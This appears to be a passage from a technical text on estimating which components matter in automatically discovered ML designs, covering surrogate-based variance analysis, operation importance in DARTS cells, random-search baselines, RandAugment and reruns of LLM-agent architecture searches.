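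To estimate how much a component matters across a large search space, researchers fit a model called a *surrogate* to the finished training runs, so that it predicts a design's score from its choices. They can then compare the average predicted score of all designs that have the component with that of all designs that lack it, including designs nobody trained. They use predictions because nobody can train every design in a large space, and the designs that a search did train are an uneven sample, as in the optimizer comparison by Fostiropoulos and Itti.

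### Splitting the variance

*An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) combines a random forest surrogate with an older statistical technique, functional analysis of variance. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the search space into boxes using a series of tests, such as whether the learning rate is above 0.01, and predicts the same score everywhere within a box. Weighting each box's prediction by the fraction of the space that the box fills gives the tree's exact average prediction over the whole space. This calculation is quick even if the space contains far too many designs to list.

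Write ŷ(x) for the predicted score of design x, and f₀ for the average of ŷ over the whole space. Let aᵢ(xᵢ) be the average over all designs in which choice i has the setting xᵢ, and aᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) the average over all designs with both of those settings. The effects are then:

- single-choice effect: fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ(xᵢ) − f₀
- joint effect of two choices: fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = aᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) − f₀ − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ)

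Joint effects of three or more choices follow the same pattern. If Vᵢ is the average of fᵢ² over all settings, and Vᵢⱼ the average of fᵢⱼ², the variance V of the predicted scores splits without remainder:

V = ΣVᵢ + ΣVᵢⱼ + (terms for larger groups)

The importance of choice i is its share of the variance, Vᵢ/V.

Suppose that a space has only two choices, whether to include component A and whether to include component B, and that the four possible designs have these accuracies:

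| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 70 | 72 |
| With A | 74 | 84 |

The average score is 75. Designs with A average 79 and designs without it average 71, so A's effect is +4 or −4 from the overall average, and its variance is 16. Designs with B average 78 and designs without it average 72, so B's effect is ±3 and its variance is 9. With these two effects alone, the design with both components would score 75 + 4 + 3 = 82. It scores 84, so the joint effect for that design is +2. The joint effect is also +2 for the design with neither component and −2 for the other two, so its variance is 4. The total variance is 29, of which A accounts for 55%, B for 31% and the joint effect for 14%.

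In this example, inserting A into the empty design adds 4 points, and removing A from the full design subtracts 12. Averaged over the space, A adds 8 points. In a space with many choices, most of the averaged designs resemble neither the baseline nor the winner. The analysis therefore can't replace a leave-one-out or insertion study, which measures a component's effect in a design that someone might use.

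Hutter and colleagues checked their method on a program that finds topics in text, for which earlier researchers had run all 288 combinations of three settings. They fitted the forest to 100 of these runs, chosen at random, and its averages closely matched those from the full set. Batch size alone explained 65% of the variance in perplexity. The interaction between batch size and the rate at which the program forgets old information explained another 18%, because the forgetting rate matters much more when batches are small. How much a setting matters depends on the score being analysed. For running time, the forgetting rate explained 54% of the variance and batch size 21%.

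The averages can also suggest why a setting works. SPEAR, a program that solves logic problems, has 20 rules for deciding which variable to consider next. On software verification problems, the best rule was to take the variables in the order they were created, while the reverse order was among the worst. SPEAR's developer had not known which of the two would do better. He realised from the result that the software that translates these problems into logic creates the important variables first.

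### What the shares depend on

In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) applied this analysis to 5,400 training runs, which took about 15 years of processor time. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and stores information in memory cells controlled by gates. People designed the LSTM, but the study varied its design systematically, comparing the standard version with eight variants that each changed one thing, on speech, handwriting and music tasks. The researchers ran a separate random search over training settings for each combination of variant and task.

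The comparison of variants is an ablation in which each variant is retuned. Removing either the forget gate, which lets the network erase its memory, or the activation function at the memory's output significantly hurt performance on all three tasks. Greff and colleagues based this comparison on the best 10% of runs for each variant, because results over all runs depend on how wide a range of settings is searched.

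Their variance analysis used the whole range of settings. The learning rate explained more than two thirds of the variance on every task, momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) explained less than 1%, and all the joint effects together explained 5% to 20%. These shares depend on the ranges the researchers chose as well as on the network. The learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², and networks at the low end generally performed badly, so a range without those failures would probably have given the learning rate a smaller share. The analysis also missed the rates that combine good performance with short training on two of the tasks, because they lay above the range.

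The number of options for a choice also affects its share of the variance. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two choices that each add one point to the score when set correctly. Suppose the first choice has two options, the second has ten, and only one option for each is correct. The variance from the first is ½ × ½ = 0.25, and the variance from the second is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The first choice therefore gets 74% of the variance and the second 26%, although each is worth one point. If the second had 100 options, its share would fall below 4%. This is a serious drawback for explaining discovered designs, since people often run a search to find one good option among many poor ones.

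Wever and colleagues propose measuring the gain from tuning instead. For each set of choices, they take the best score that can be reached by changing those choices while the rest stay at a baseline. They then divide the credit with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. In the example, each choice gets one point, however many options it has.

They also compared this measure with an ablation, using a language model trained on LM1B, the news sentences from the Primer search. In the ablation, most of the tuned model's improvement over its default settings came from the learning rate. But when they measured how much the model could gain from tuning, learning rate and momentum were equally important, and their gains overlapped. The search had tuned the learning rate, but tuning momentum instead could have given a similar improvement, which an ablation of the tuned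 model alone would not have shown.

### Importance near the best designs

Much of the variance in scores across a search space may come from the difference between terrible and mediocre designs, which doesn't help explain why the winner is better than other good designs. Hutter and colleagues reduced this problem by treating every score worse than a chosen threshold as equal to it, so that only differences among better designs remained.

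Ignoring differences among poor configurations can change the result completely. For CPLEX, a commercial program for optimization problems, single-choice effects explained 55% of the variance on one set of problems. Capping every score outside the best quarter reduced that figure to 2%. Most of the original variance came from choices where changing the default can do great damage but can't improve performance.

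Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023), in *PED-ANOVA*, object that capping still averages over the poor designs, even though it makes their scores equal. They define *local importance* as a choice's share of the variance within a chosen region, such as the best 10% of designs. *Global importance* is the same share over the whole space. To estimate local importance quickly, they check whether each setting becomes more or less common as designs improve. If a setting has frequency q among the best 10% and p among the best 1%, it contributes q × (p/q − 1)², and the choice's score is proportional to the sum over its settings.

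Suppose that half of the best 10% of designs use data augmentation, and that 90% of the best 1% do. The sum is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64, with one term for using augmentation and one for not using it. If half of both groups used it, the sum would be zero. The method needs only these frequencies for each choice, so it can handle 100 million designs in about a minute.

Watanabe and colleagues tested it on a search space for CIFAR-10 that combines the architecture of a cell with training settings. A surrogate supplied the scores. The table shows some of the choices, and each figure is a percentage of the total for single choices. The first column uses functional analysis of variance on the raw scores and the others use the frequency method, so the rankings are more comparable than the exact percentages.

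| Choice | Whole space, raw scores | Reaching the best 1% from the whole space | Reaching the best 1% from the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third operation in the cell | 64.7 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Width of the network | 1.6 | 35.3 | 9.1 |
| Data augmentation | 0.0 | 13.2 | 28.3 |
| Learning rate | 1.4 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Activation function | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The third operation has by far the largest share of the raw variance (first column), but the best 1% of designs use its options about equally often. Its share is probably large because some of its options do severe damage in the rest of the space. Data augmentation accounts for almost none of the raw variance, but it is the most important choice for getting from the best 10% to the best 1%. Simplifying the search space based on the first column would therefore have kept the wrong choices.

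Width matters a great deal for reaching the best 1% of designs from the whole space, but much less for reaching it from the best 10%, because most of the best 10% already have the same width. These figures are easy to misread, because a narrower network might still do much worse. A component that every good design shares has no local importance, since it doesn't vary among them, but every one of them may depend on it. To explain why a winning design works, a researcher therefore needs to measure importance across the whole space as well as local importance.

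These methods assume that the same choices apply to every design. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) extends the frequency method to spaces where some choices exist only if another choice is made, such as settings that only one optimizer has. An agent that writes code has no fixed list of choices, so researchers would first have to decide which features of its designs to count.

### Scoring every operation in a cell

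The DARTS space is better suited to this kind of analysis because every cell contains eight operations of seven known types. The types are two sizes of separable convolution (which filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels), two sizes of dilated convolution (which spreads its filter over a wider area), two kinds of pooling, and the skip connection. Each cell has 14 places where an operation could go. Wan and colleagues examined the good architectures one operation at a time.

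The study builds on NAS-Bench-301, a benchmark whose creators trained more than 50,000 of the roughly 10¹⁸ architectures in its search space on CIFAR-10. Some were chosen at random, and more than ten search methods found the others. The benchmark includes a surrogate model made of decision trees, which predicts the accuracy of any architecture in the space. Wan and colleagues focused on the best 5% of the trained architectures.

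To find the *operation importance* of an operation o in cell α, they considered all its neighbours, meaning the cells that differ from α only in that operation. A neighbour either has a different type of operation in the same place or has the same operation connected to a different point. If N is the set of neighbours and y is accuracy, the formula is:

OI(α, o) = (1/|N|) · Σ y(neighbour) − y(α)

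For example, if a cell has an accuracy of 94.5% and its neighbours average 94.2%, the operation importance is −0.3 points. A negative value means that changing the operation lowers accuracy on average, a positive value means that changing it raises accuracy, and a value near zero means that changing it makes little difference. Wan and colleagues called an operation important if its value exceeded 0.1 points in either direction, which is about how much the accuracy of the better architectures varies between random seeds.

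An operation that feeds the last node has nine neighbours, six from changing its type and three from changing its starting point. Counting the same way for all sixteen operations in the two cells gives 120 neighbours per architecture, or more than 300,000 for the whole study. Nobody could train that many, so the researchers used the surrogate's predictions for y and checked their main findings by training fewer networks.

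Operation importance is measured by replacing an operation with the alternatives in the search space, whereas leave-one-out ablation removes it. An operation can therefore score near zero even when the network needs an operation in that position, if almost any alternative works about as well. Wan and colleagues think this may be true of separable convolutions. Good cells contain many of them, but their exact positions seem to matter less than those of the skip connections.

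### Checking the predictions by training

By this measure, only a fraction of the operations in good cells matter. Wan and colleagues tested this by disabling the operations of 30 good architectures one after another, in an order based on operation importance, and retraining each network from scratch at every stage. They could not have used the surrogate instead of retraining, because it accepts only cells with all their operations in place.

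Starting with the least important operations, they had to disable about six of the sixteen before accuracy fell significantly. They had to disable almost half to lower accuracy as much as disabling the two most important ones did. When they started with the most important operations, accuracy fell quickly, and some networks stopped learning altogether. The surrogate had therefore ranked the operations well, although its training data included no cells with operations missing. Disabling several operations together is also a stricter test than a leave-one-out study, which can make two operations look unimportant when each can replace the other.

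The researchers used another 30 architectures to test the reduce cell, which appears at only two places in the network. Replacing it with a copy of the normal cell did not significantly change accuracy, while replacing the normal cell with a copy of the reduce cell lowered it. Filling the reduce cell with only skip connections did some harm, but much less than doing the same to the normal cell. So searching for a separate reduce cell multiplies the number of possible architectures by about a billion but has little effect on the result.

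Four of the seven operation types were also redundant. Good normal cells consist almost entirely of separable convolutions and skip connections, and when dilated convolutions or pooling appear, they are almost never important. Wan and colleagues suggest that pooling is redundant because the designers of the search space had already put pooling layers between the cells. In the worst 5% of architectures, pooling is common and lowers accuracy, probably because too much pooling discards information.

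### The pattern that good cells share

To find out how the important operations work together, Wan and colleagues treated each good cell as a graph and deleted every operation that was not important. They then used frequent subgraph mining to find the connected patterns that remained in at least 5% of the graphs. Simple patterns are common in any collection of graphs, so the researchers also drew a random set of operations from each cell, equal in number to its important ones. They ranked each pattern by how much more often it occurred among the important operations than in the random sets.

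Almost all the top patterns contained a *residual link*, a skip connection that carries the cell's input past one or more operations, here separable convolutions, and adds it to their output. About 98.5% of the top architectures had a residual link, compared with about half of randomly sampled ones. Skip connections in other positions had little value. Two well-known networks designed by people also use residual links: they are the defining feature of ResNet, and Xception combines them with separable convolutions.

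An analysis of variance within the top architectures would have assigned almost no importance to the residual link, because nearly all of them have one. Operation importance avoids this problem because it compares each cell with neighbours that may not be good. When a neighbour lacks the residual link, its predicted accuracy is lower, and the method attributes the difference to the skip connection.

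The pattern could have come from the particular search methods behind the benchmark, so Wan and colleagues examined six more recent published cells, five of which were found by other methods. The cells look quite different from one another, but the important operations in all of them form residual links with separable convolutions. Much of the variety among discovered cells is in parts that hardly affect accuracy.

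### Random cells under two rules

A pattern can be common among good designs without being the reason they are good. To find out whether this one is enough by itself, Wan and colleagues generated random cells that followed two rules:

1. Skip connections link both of the cell's inputs to its first node.
2. Every other operation is a separable convolution, in either of the two sizes.

Everything else was random. By calculation, the rules leave about 11,500 possible cells out of a billion.

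The researchers sampled 100 architectures under these rules. The surrogate predicted an average error of 5.24% and a worst error of 5.46%. Less than 1% of the architectures in the benchmark beat that average, and 5% beat the worst. Cells that followed only one of the rules varied more. When the researchers trained 30 of the 100 from scratch, the errors again fell within a narrow range.

They then built two of the random architectures at full size, with 20 cells instead of eight, and trained them for 600 epochs instead of 100. Their errors on CIFAR-10 were 2.27% and 2.29%. Nine published architectures, retrained in the same way, had errors between 2.27% and 2.92%, and only one matched the better random architecture. On ImageNet, the two random architectures had errors of 24.4% and 23.9%, compared with 24.0% for the best of the published architectures. Noise on ImageNet is perhaps 0.2 to 0.5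 points, so these three results are effectively tied.

The search methods therefore contribute little to the accuracy of the published cells. Most of that accuracy comes from a pattern people already knew, placed in a search space built from operations that had worked well in earlier networks.

Size may also have helped the random architectures. Separable convolutions have weights, while pooling and skip connections have none, so the second rule tends to produce larger networks. On ImageNet, each random architecture had 5.7 million weights, while the published ones had between 4.3 and 5.6 million. Wan and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing some of the convolutions with skip connections, and found that also allowing pooling didn't improve the balance between error and size. This suggests that pooling is redundant in smaller networks too, but it doesn't show how the random architectures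 would compare with the published ones at equal size.

In a further test, the researchers edited the nine published architectures to fit the pattern. They replaced other operation types with the permitted ones, added residual links where they were missing, and used the normal cell in place of the reduce cell. They did not change the wiring. Most architectures needed no more than two edits besides replacing the reduce cell, and none needed more than four.

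Error fell in six of the nine architectures and rose by 0.02 to 0.04 points in the other three. The largest improvement was 0.44 points, in the architecture that had started with the highest error, and the other five were between 0.08 and 0.15. Wan and colleagues put the noise in a CIFAR-10 score at 0.05 to 0.1 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.07 to 0.14. Most of these improvements could therefore be chance. The test is better evidence that the edits did no harm, and so that the features they removed, including the separate reduce cells, contributed little.

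### What a surrogate can get wrong

A decision tree gives no importance to a choice it never splits on. The choice may have no effect, or there may have been too few training runs to reveal one. A surrogate fitted to too few runs can therefore make a component look inert, just as an ablation with too few seeds can. Wan and colleagues found many operations with an importance close to zero, and without the retrained networks they could not have told how many of those values came from the surrogate's limits.

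Surrogates also take longer to learn joint effects than single ones. Wever and colleagues examined the surrogate inside SMAC, a program that searches for good settings, at several points during a run of about 6,000 evaluations. The surrogate identified the most important single choices early. After 1% of the run, it also showed large joint effects between many choices, but it needed many more evaluations to get those right. An analysis of the log from a short search may therefore show interactions that don't exist.

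A good search spends most of its runs on promising designs, so a surrogate fitted to its log has only a few early examples from which to predict the rest of the space. Global importance gives those predictions as much weight as the well-tested ones, while local importance near the best designs depends less on them. For data from a guided search, Watanabe and colleagues recommend comparing how often a setting appears among the best designs with how often it appears among all the designs tried, instead of assuming that the search tried every setting equally often.

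In a small enough space, researchers can train every design instead of relying on a surrogate. NAS-Bench-201 uses a simpler cell, with five options for each of six places, and its creators trained all 15,625 possible cells. Wan and colleagues applied versions of their two rules to this space. By calculation, 32 cells satisfy both rules, and these include the best cell on each of three image datasets. But requiring the residual link without restricting the other operations made no significant difference, so the link may matter less here than in DARTS.

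Few search spaces have 50,000 trained examples, so Wan and colleagues also tested the analysis with less data. They fitted a different surrogate, a group of neural networks, to 200 random DARTS architectures. Its predictions for another 200 had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those of the original surrogate. It reproduced most of the findings, including the one about residual links with separable convolutions, though its estimates of operation importance varied more.

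The researchers took the scores for the 200 architectures from the original surrogate, which had learned from more than 50,000 training runs. They didn't train the 200 architectures, although the paper describes this step as training as few as 200. The predicted scores contain no fresh noise from random seeds and may be smoother than real results. With 200 real training runs, the smaller surrogate would probably be less accurate, and small effects, such as those near the 0.1-point threshold, would be the hardest to recover.

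## What does running the search again in a changed space reveal?

In a *re-search*, researchers run the search again after changing the method that picks candidates, the designs it may produce, the task or the starting point. This tests whether the search needed all of its options to find a good design. If it does as well without some of them, those options were not the reason for the original result. A surrogate can't show this, although it can estimate which choices matter across a search space.

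Running the search again without a component can give a different result from a leave-one-out ablation, because the new search can find a substitute. Removing squared ReLU from Primer-EZ makes it worse, but a search that could not square anything might have multiplied two projections together instead, as in ReGLU. In that case, Primer-EZ would depend on squared ReLU even though a good design would not need it.

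The budget also affects the result. If a large space contains a smaller one, its best design is at least as good as the smaller space's best. A search with a hundred trials may still do better in the smaller space, because it wastes fewer of them. The result of a repeated search therefore depends on the space, the search method and the budget together.

### Replacing the search method with chance

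The DARTS space is named after a search method that trains a weighted blend of all the operations and keeps those with the largest weights. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared this method with random search in the same spaces. One version of their random search trained hundreds of architectures for one epoch, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and so on. The other trained a single large network containing every architecture in the space, used its weights to score thousands of random architectures without training each one, and then retrained the best from scratch.

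| Search method | Perplexity on news text | Error on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 8 or 24 architectures | 59.4 | 3.29 ± 0.15 |
| Random with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 ± 0.13 |
| Random with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85 ± 0.08 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76 ± 0.09 |
| DARTS, run again by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 ± 0.12 |

The top row is the random baseline from the DARTS paper, with eight architectures for text and 24 for images. DARTS lowers the image error by 0.53 points relative to that baseline, but by only 0.09 points relative to random search with shared weights. Most of the apparent benefit of DARTS therefore came from scoring many candidates with little compute, which random search can also do.

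The comparison is slightly biased toward random search, whose image network had 4.3 million weights, compared with 3.3 million for the DARTS network. Li and Talwalkar also tried several settings for their shared-weights method before choosing one, although they point out that nobody knows how much tuning the DARTS settings required.

Random search still picks the best of many candidates. To test whether picking matters at all, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared searched architectures with the average random one. For each combination of eight search methods and five image datasets, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same space, and trained all sixteen the same way. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched architectures did worse on average than the random ones. Only one method, PDARTS, did better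 on all five datasets.

Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the worst reached 96.18%. When the researchers trained 32 random architectures with two seeds each, the two scores differed by 0.13 points on average. This works out to seed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.12 points, so roughly a quarter of the variance among the 214 networks came from the random seed.

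The training recipe had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures with recipes ranging from basic to elaborate, and accuracy differed by more than 3 points between the two extremes. On the same dataset, the largest gain from any search method was 0.69 points. A published accuracy can therefore depend more on the training recipe than on the architecture.

Finally, they replaced the operations in the space with deliberately clumsy ones, including plain convolutions as wide as 11 × 11 pixels. Accuracy over 56 random architectures changed by only 0.18 points. They conclude that the hand-designed layout of the cell accounts for most of the accuracy. This fits with Wan and colleagues' finding that random cells built under two simple rules match published ones. However, plain convolutions need more weights than separable ones, so the clumsy operations might have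 done worse at equal size.

### Open-ended spaces

Researchers who search over whole programs can reply that random search is competitive only in spaces that people have already filled with good designs. It is not competitive in Primer's space, where 78% of random programs failed within five minutes of training.

Random programs are also very easy to beat in such a space, so beating them reveals little about how Primer's search succeeded. A stronger baseline would start from the Transformer, as the evolutionary search did, and apply random mutations without building on the successful ones. If it found an equally good design in the same number of trials, the starting point and the mutations would explain the result, and selection over many generations would have added nothing.

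*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* shows how much the results of random search depend on the space being searched. A language model designs a network and divides it into slots, each with several interchangeable modules. A conventional search then looks for the best combination. With 160 trials in these spaces, random search reached an error of 11.28% on CIFARTile, a task in which the network counts the different kinds of object in four small pictures. In einspace, a much broader space that builds networks from basic operations, random search with 1,000 trials reached an error of 69.10%. Guessing among the four possible answers gives an error of 75%.

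The network that the language model designed for CIFARTile already had an error of 11.20% before the random search began, so random search in the space around it found nothing better. The training recipes also differed (300 epochs with the slots and 64 in einspace), so the change of space doesn't explain the whole gap between the two results.

### Shrinking the space

AutoAugment, the earlier search for a fixed data-augmentation policy, chose from about 10³² policies. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) removed nearly all of these choices. The method applies N operations to each image, drawing each one with equal probability from a list of 14 and giving them all the same strength M. Only N and M remain to be set, which leaves about a hundred policies, and the researchers tried five of them for CIFAR-10.

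| Task and network | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with 4,000 images, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 83.5 | 87.7 | 86.8 |
| COCO object detection, ResNet-101 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.1 |

The figures are accuracy in percent, except on COCO, where they are precision scores. In the first two rows, replacing the detailed choices in AutoAugment's policy with two numbers did not lower the score. RandAugment also came within 0.1 points of the schedules from Ho and colleagues' method in all five comparisons between them, without searching for a schedule. This adds to the doubt about whether the order of those augmentations mattered.

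The result for EfficientNet-B7 is harder to interpret because Cubuk and colleagues changed two things at once. They shrank the space and tuned the policy on the real task, which the smaller space made practical. AutoAugment had searched on a small proxy task with about a tenth of ImageNet's classes. In separate experiments, Cubuk and colleagues found that the best strength M rises with the size of the network and of the training set, so a policy tuned on a small task is probably too weak for a large one. Choosing M on the proxy task and then using it on the full one would show how much of the 0.6-point gain came from direct tuning.

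RandAugment does worse in the last two rows, so some of the removed freedom was useful there. On the small version of CIFAR-10, restoring part of that freedom by learning how often to apply each operation raised accuracy from 86.8% to 87.4%. On COCO, AutoAugment also had special operations that RandAugment lacked.

RandAugment succeeded with a smaller search space, but the list of operations still matters because every policy in that space draws on it. Cubuk and colleagues tested the effect of the operations by training with random subsets of them. Adding rotation to a subset raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, while adding posterize, which reduces the number of colour levels, lowered it by 0.3. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of operations available. The benefit of learned augmentation therefore seems to come mainly from applying varied operations at a suitable strength.

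### Changing the task

A researcher can also keep the search space the same and change the task. If a component keeps appearing in designs found for one version of the task but not for another, the difference between the versions is a clue to what the component does.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an evolutionary search for whole learning algorithms. Starting from empty programs, the search found neural networks trained by gradient descent, although such programs are very rare in the search space. The researchers then started the search from an existing algorithm and varied the task. The search produced operations resembling dropout when the task needed regularization, which discourages a network from memorising its training examples. It produced a decaying learning rate when the task required faster convergence.

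People already use dropout and learning-rate decay for these purposes, so the results are a check on the method. For an unfamiliar component, the same experiment could suggest a purpose. An inert component, such as Primer's multiplication by −1.12, should appear about equally often regardless of the task.

This kind of evidence requires repeated searches on both versions of the task, because random mutation can produce a component once by accident. With ten searches on each version, if the component appears in five searches on one version and none on the other, an exact test gives p ≈ 0.03. If it appears in four and none, p ≈ 0.09. A component's absence is weaker evidence than its presence, since it might help but require several mutations that evolution rarely makes together.

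When a language model runs the search, the researcher can keep the task the same and change the information the model gets about it. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* compares searches with and without a description of the data on four tasks. On two tasks that involve adding or multiplying the digits in an image, the description cut the error from 2.42% to 0.88% and from 3.53% to 1.03%. It made almost no difference on a task that involves identifying the author of a text. Part of the success on the digit tasks therefore seems to come from information about the arithmetic.

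The error in predicting the result of a chess game was 31.39% without the description and 35.34% with it. Chance could easily explain this difference, because ten repeated searches without a description had a standard deviation of 2.82 points, which implies a standard error of about 4 points for the difference between two single searches. The language model had also recognised the chess positions without being told, so the description gave it little new information.

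### Forbidding a class of edits

Wijaya measured the value of architecture changes by forbidding them in one of the study's four conditions. The restricted agent's instructions ruled out new layers, new activation functions and every other structural change. Both agents ran on GPT-5.4. Each search used about 100 training runs, and the whole study used 3,106.

The table gives the average of the best scores from each condition's searches, in bits per byte, where lower is better. There were five full searches each for English text and molecule strings, and three in every other search condition.

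| Condition | English text | Molecule strings | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified baseline | 1.1528 | 0.5961 | 3.9767 |
| Agent, hyperparameters only | 1.1470 | 0.5806 | 3.9761 |
| Random architectures, default hyperparameters | 1.1301 | 0.5914 | 3.9707 |
| Agent, architecture and hyperparameters | 1.1228 | 0.5858 | 3.9669 |

Wijaya defines the contribution of hyperparameters as the restricted agent's gain over the baseline, and the contribution of architecture as the full agent's gain minus that amount. On English text, the full agent gained 0.0299 and the restricted one 0.0058, so hyperparameters account for 19% of the gain and architecture for 81%. On molecule strings, the restricted agent gained more than the full one, so the shares are 151% for hyperparameters and −51% for architecture.

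A negative share does not mean that architecture changes are harmful. The full agent could leave the architecture alone, and its best search on molecules reached 0.5808, level with the restricted agent's three searches. Its other four searches did worse, probably because the agent used trials on structural changes that didn't help. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, limiting network size similarly improved the result on two of three tasks.

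The evidence that the restricted agent did better on molecules is also weaker than Wijaya's abstract suggests. The abstract reports p = 0.001 for this claim, but in the detailed results that value is for the comparison between the restricted agent and the baseline. The difference between the two agents' best scores was not significant (p = 0.246), though the restricted agent did improve significantly faster during the search (p = 0.015).

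### What a remainder contains

Let H be the gain from changing only hyperparameters, A the gain from changing only the architecture, and J the interaction between them. If the search finds the best architecture and hyperparameters, the total gain is H + A + J. Subtracting H leaves A + J, so Wijaya's method attributes the whole interaction to architecture. For example, a new architecture might be useful only with a lower learning rate. The restricted agent would gain nothing from that rate, so the method would attribute to architecture a gain that needs both changes. In practice, the remainder also includes any loss from spreading the same number of trials over a larger space.

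Reversing the order of subtraction gives a rough check. The random sampler changed the architecture and kept the default hyperparameters, so its gain estimates A. On English text it gained 0.0227, or 76% of the full agent's improvement. The remainder method gives 81%, so architecture accounts for most of the improvement by either method. On molecules, the sampler gained 0.0047, or 45% of the full agent's improvement, while the remainder method gives −51%, so even the sign of architecture's share depends on the method. The check is rough because the sampler lacked the agent's guidance and chose from a short list of designs.

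Luck adds to H because the baseline is a single training run, while each search's result is the best of about 100. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average. If the seed noise had a standard deviation of 0.002, an agent whose edits did nothing would appear to gain 0.005, nearly as much as the restricted agent gained on English text. Luck affects the gap between the two agents less, because both results are the best of about the same number of runs.

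### Separating architecture from recipe

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* uses a similar control but starts from the first architecture that the language model proposed for each task. The researchers let the model change only the training recipe for 160 trials and compared the result with 160 trials in which it could change both the recipe and the architecture. The table gives test errors in percent, except for Darcy Flow, a fluid-flow problem with its own error measure.

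| Task | First architecture | Recipe only | Recipe and architecture | Recipe's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical (images projected onto a sphere) | 77.32 | 68.41 | 45.08 | 28% |
| CIFARTile | 69.64 | 57.23 | 11.20 | 21% |
| Chesseract (chess results) | 44.57 | 40.93 | 33.84 | 34% |
| NinaPro (hand gestures) | 13.81 | 10.32 | 8.35 | 64% |
| Darcy Flow | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 18% |
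| Language (which language a word is from) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.85 | none to divide |

The paper reports that architecture search helped far more than recipe tuning on every task except Language. On NinaPro, however, recipe tuning alone accounts for almost two thirds of the gain. On Language, the full search lowered the error on the validation data it used to choose designs but raised it on the test data.

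The share of the improvement credited to architecture also depends on how bad the first architecture was. On CIFARTile, an ordinary ResNet-18 has an error of 52.87%. The language model's first proposal had an error of 69.64% and was still worse than ResNet-18 after 160 trials of recipe tuning. Part of the improvement credited to architecture therefore came from repairing a poor first proposal. In another experiment, the researchers started from ResNet-18 and searched a slotted space built around it. This lowered the error to 21.99%, so architecture search is valuable on this task even from a reasonable start.

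The researchers also retrained their final architectures with the fixed recipe used for einspace. The architectures still beat einspace's own on four of the six tasks, so their advantage on those tasks doesn't depend on the recipes the language model chose, though its size does. On Spherical, switching to the einspace recipe raised the error from 38.71% to 58.83%. On Chesseract, the error fell slightly, from 31.39% to 30.79%, so the language model's recipe for that task was no better than a standard one.

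An even simpler control skips the search and copies a recipe from another network. Baghel, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Curating Same-Family Neural Networks for LLM-Guided Model Improvement*, gave a language model a successful network as an example and asked it to improve a weak one. On CIFAR-10, the example raised the best accuracy by 26.5 points. Copying its recipe unchanged accounted for 18.7 of those points, and the language model's adjustments for 7.8. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, copying lowered accuracy by 3 points and the adjustments raised it by 59. These networks trained for only one epoch, so the figures may mostly reflect which recipes help a network learn quickly.

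### How many searches a comparison needs

Retraining one discovered design with ten seeds shows how well that design performs, but not how well the search performs, because another search would return a different design. When the search is rerun in a changed space, the sample size is therefore the number of searches in each condition, however many training runs each search contains.

On Spherical, the full system in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* had a headline error of 38.71%. Over ten searches, its error averaged 45.21%, with a standard deviation of 3.93 points. Searching the slotted space improved the language model's design by 6.4 points in the headline run, but by only 2.2 points on average. A single random search of the same kind of space reached 43.96%, which looks much worse than the headline error but is slightly better than the full system's average.

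Li and Talwalkar found similar variation. When they repeated their shared-weights search on news text, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, which turned a narrow win over DARTS into a loss. On CIFAR-10, six searches produced designs with average errors between 2.85% and 3.00%, and their main comparison used the best of the six. The standard deviation between these searches was about 0.065 points. By the formula for planning seeds, detecting a difference of about 0.065 points between two methods would take 16 searches with each, or roughly 310 GPU-days in total.

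Wijaya's results come from three to five searches per condition. On English text, all five full searches beat all three restricted ones. There are 56 ways to divide eight results into groups of five and three, so a two-sided test based only on their order gives p = 2/56, or 0.036. Wijaya's p-value of 0.009 comes from a test that also uses the size of the gap and assumes the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The result is convincing by either test. With three searches against three, as on proteins, the order-based test cannot give a p-value below 0.10.

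The way the protein gains were divided also depended on a single search. One of the three restricted searches ended at 3.9901, worse than the unmodified baseline. Hyperparameters get 6% of the credit with that search included and would get 77% without it. It isn't legitimate to drop a result because it looks odd, but the size of the change shows that three searches can establish very little.

Sharing part of the search between two conditions can reduce the number of searches needed. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* ran ten searches on Spherical, each of which first produced a language-model design and then tried to improve it. Measured within each search, the improvement was significant (p = 0.014). If the two sets of ten results had come from separate searches, the same average difference would have been only about 1.2 standard errors. Wijaya's comparison could use the same approach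 by letting an agent search freely for 50 runs, copying its state, and then forbidding architecture edits in one copy.

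## Why can removing one part at a time mislead?

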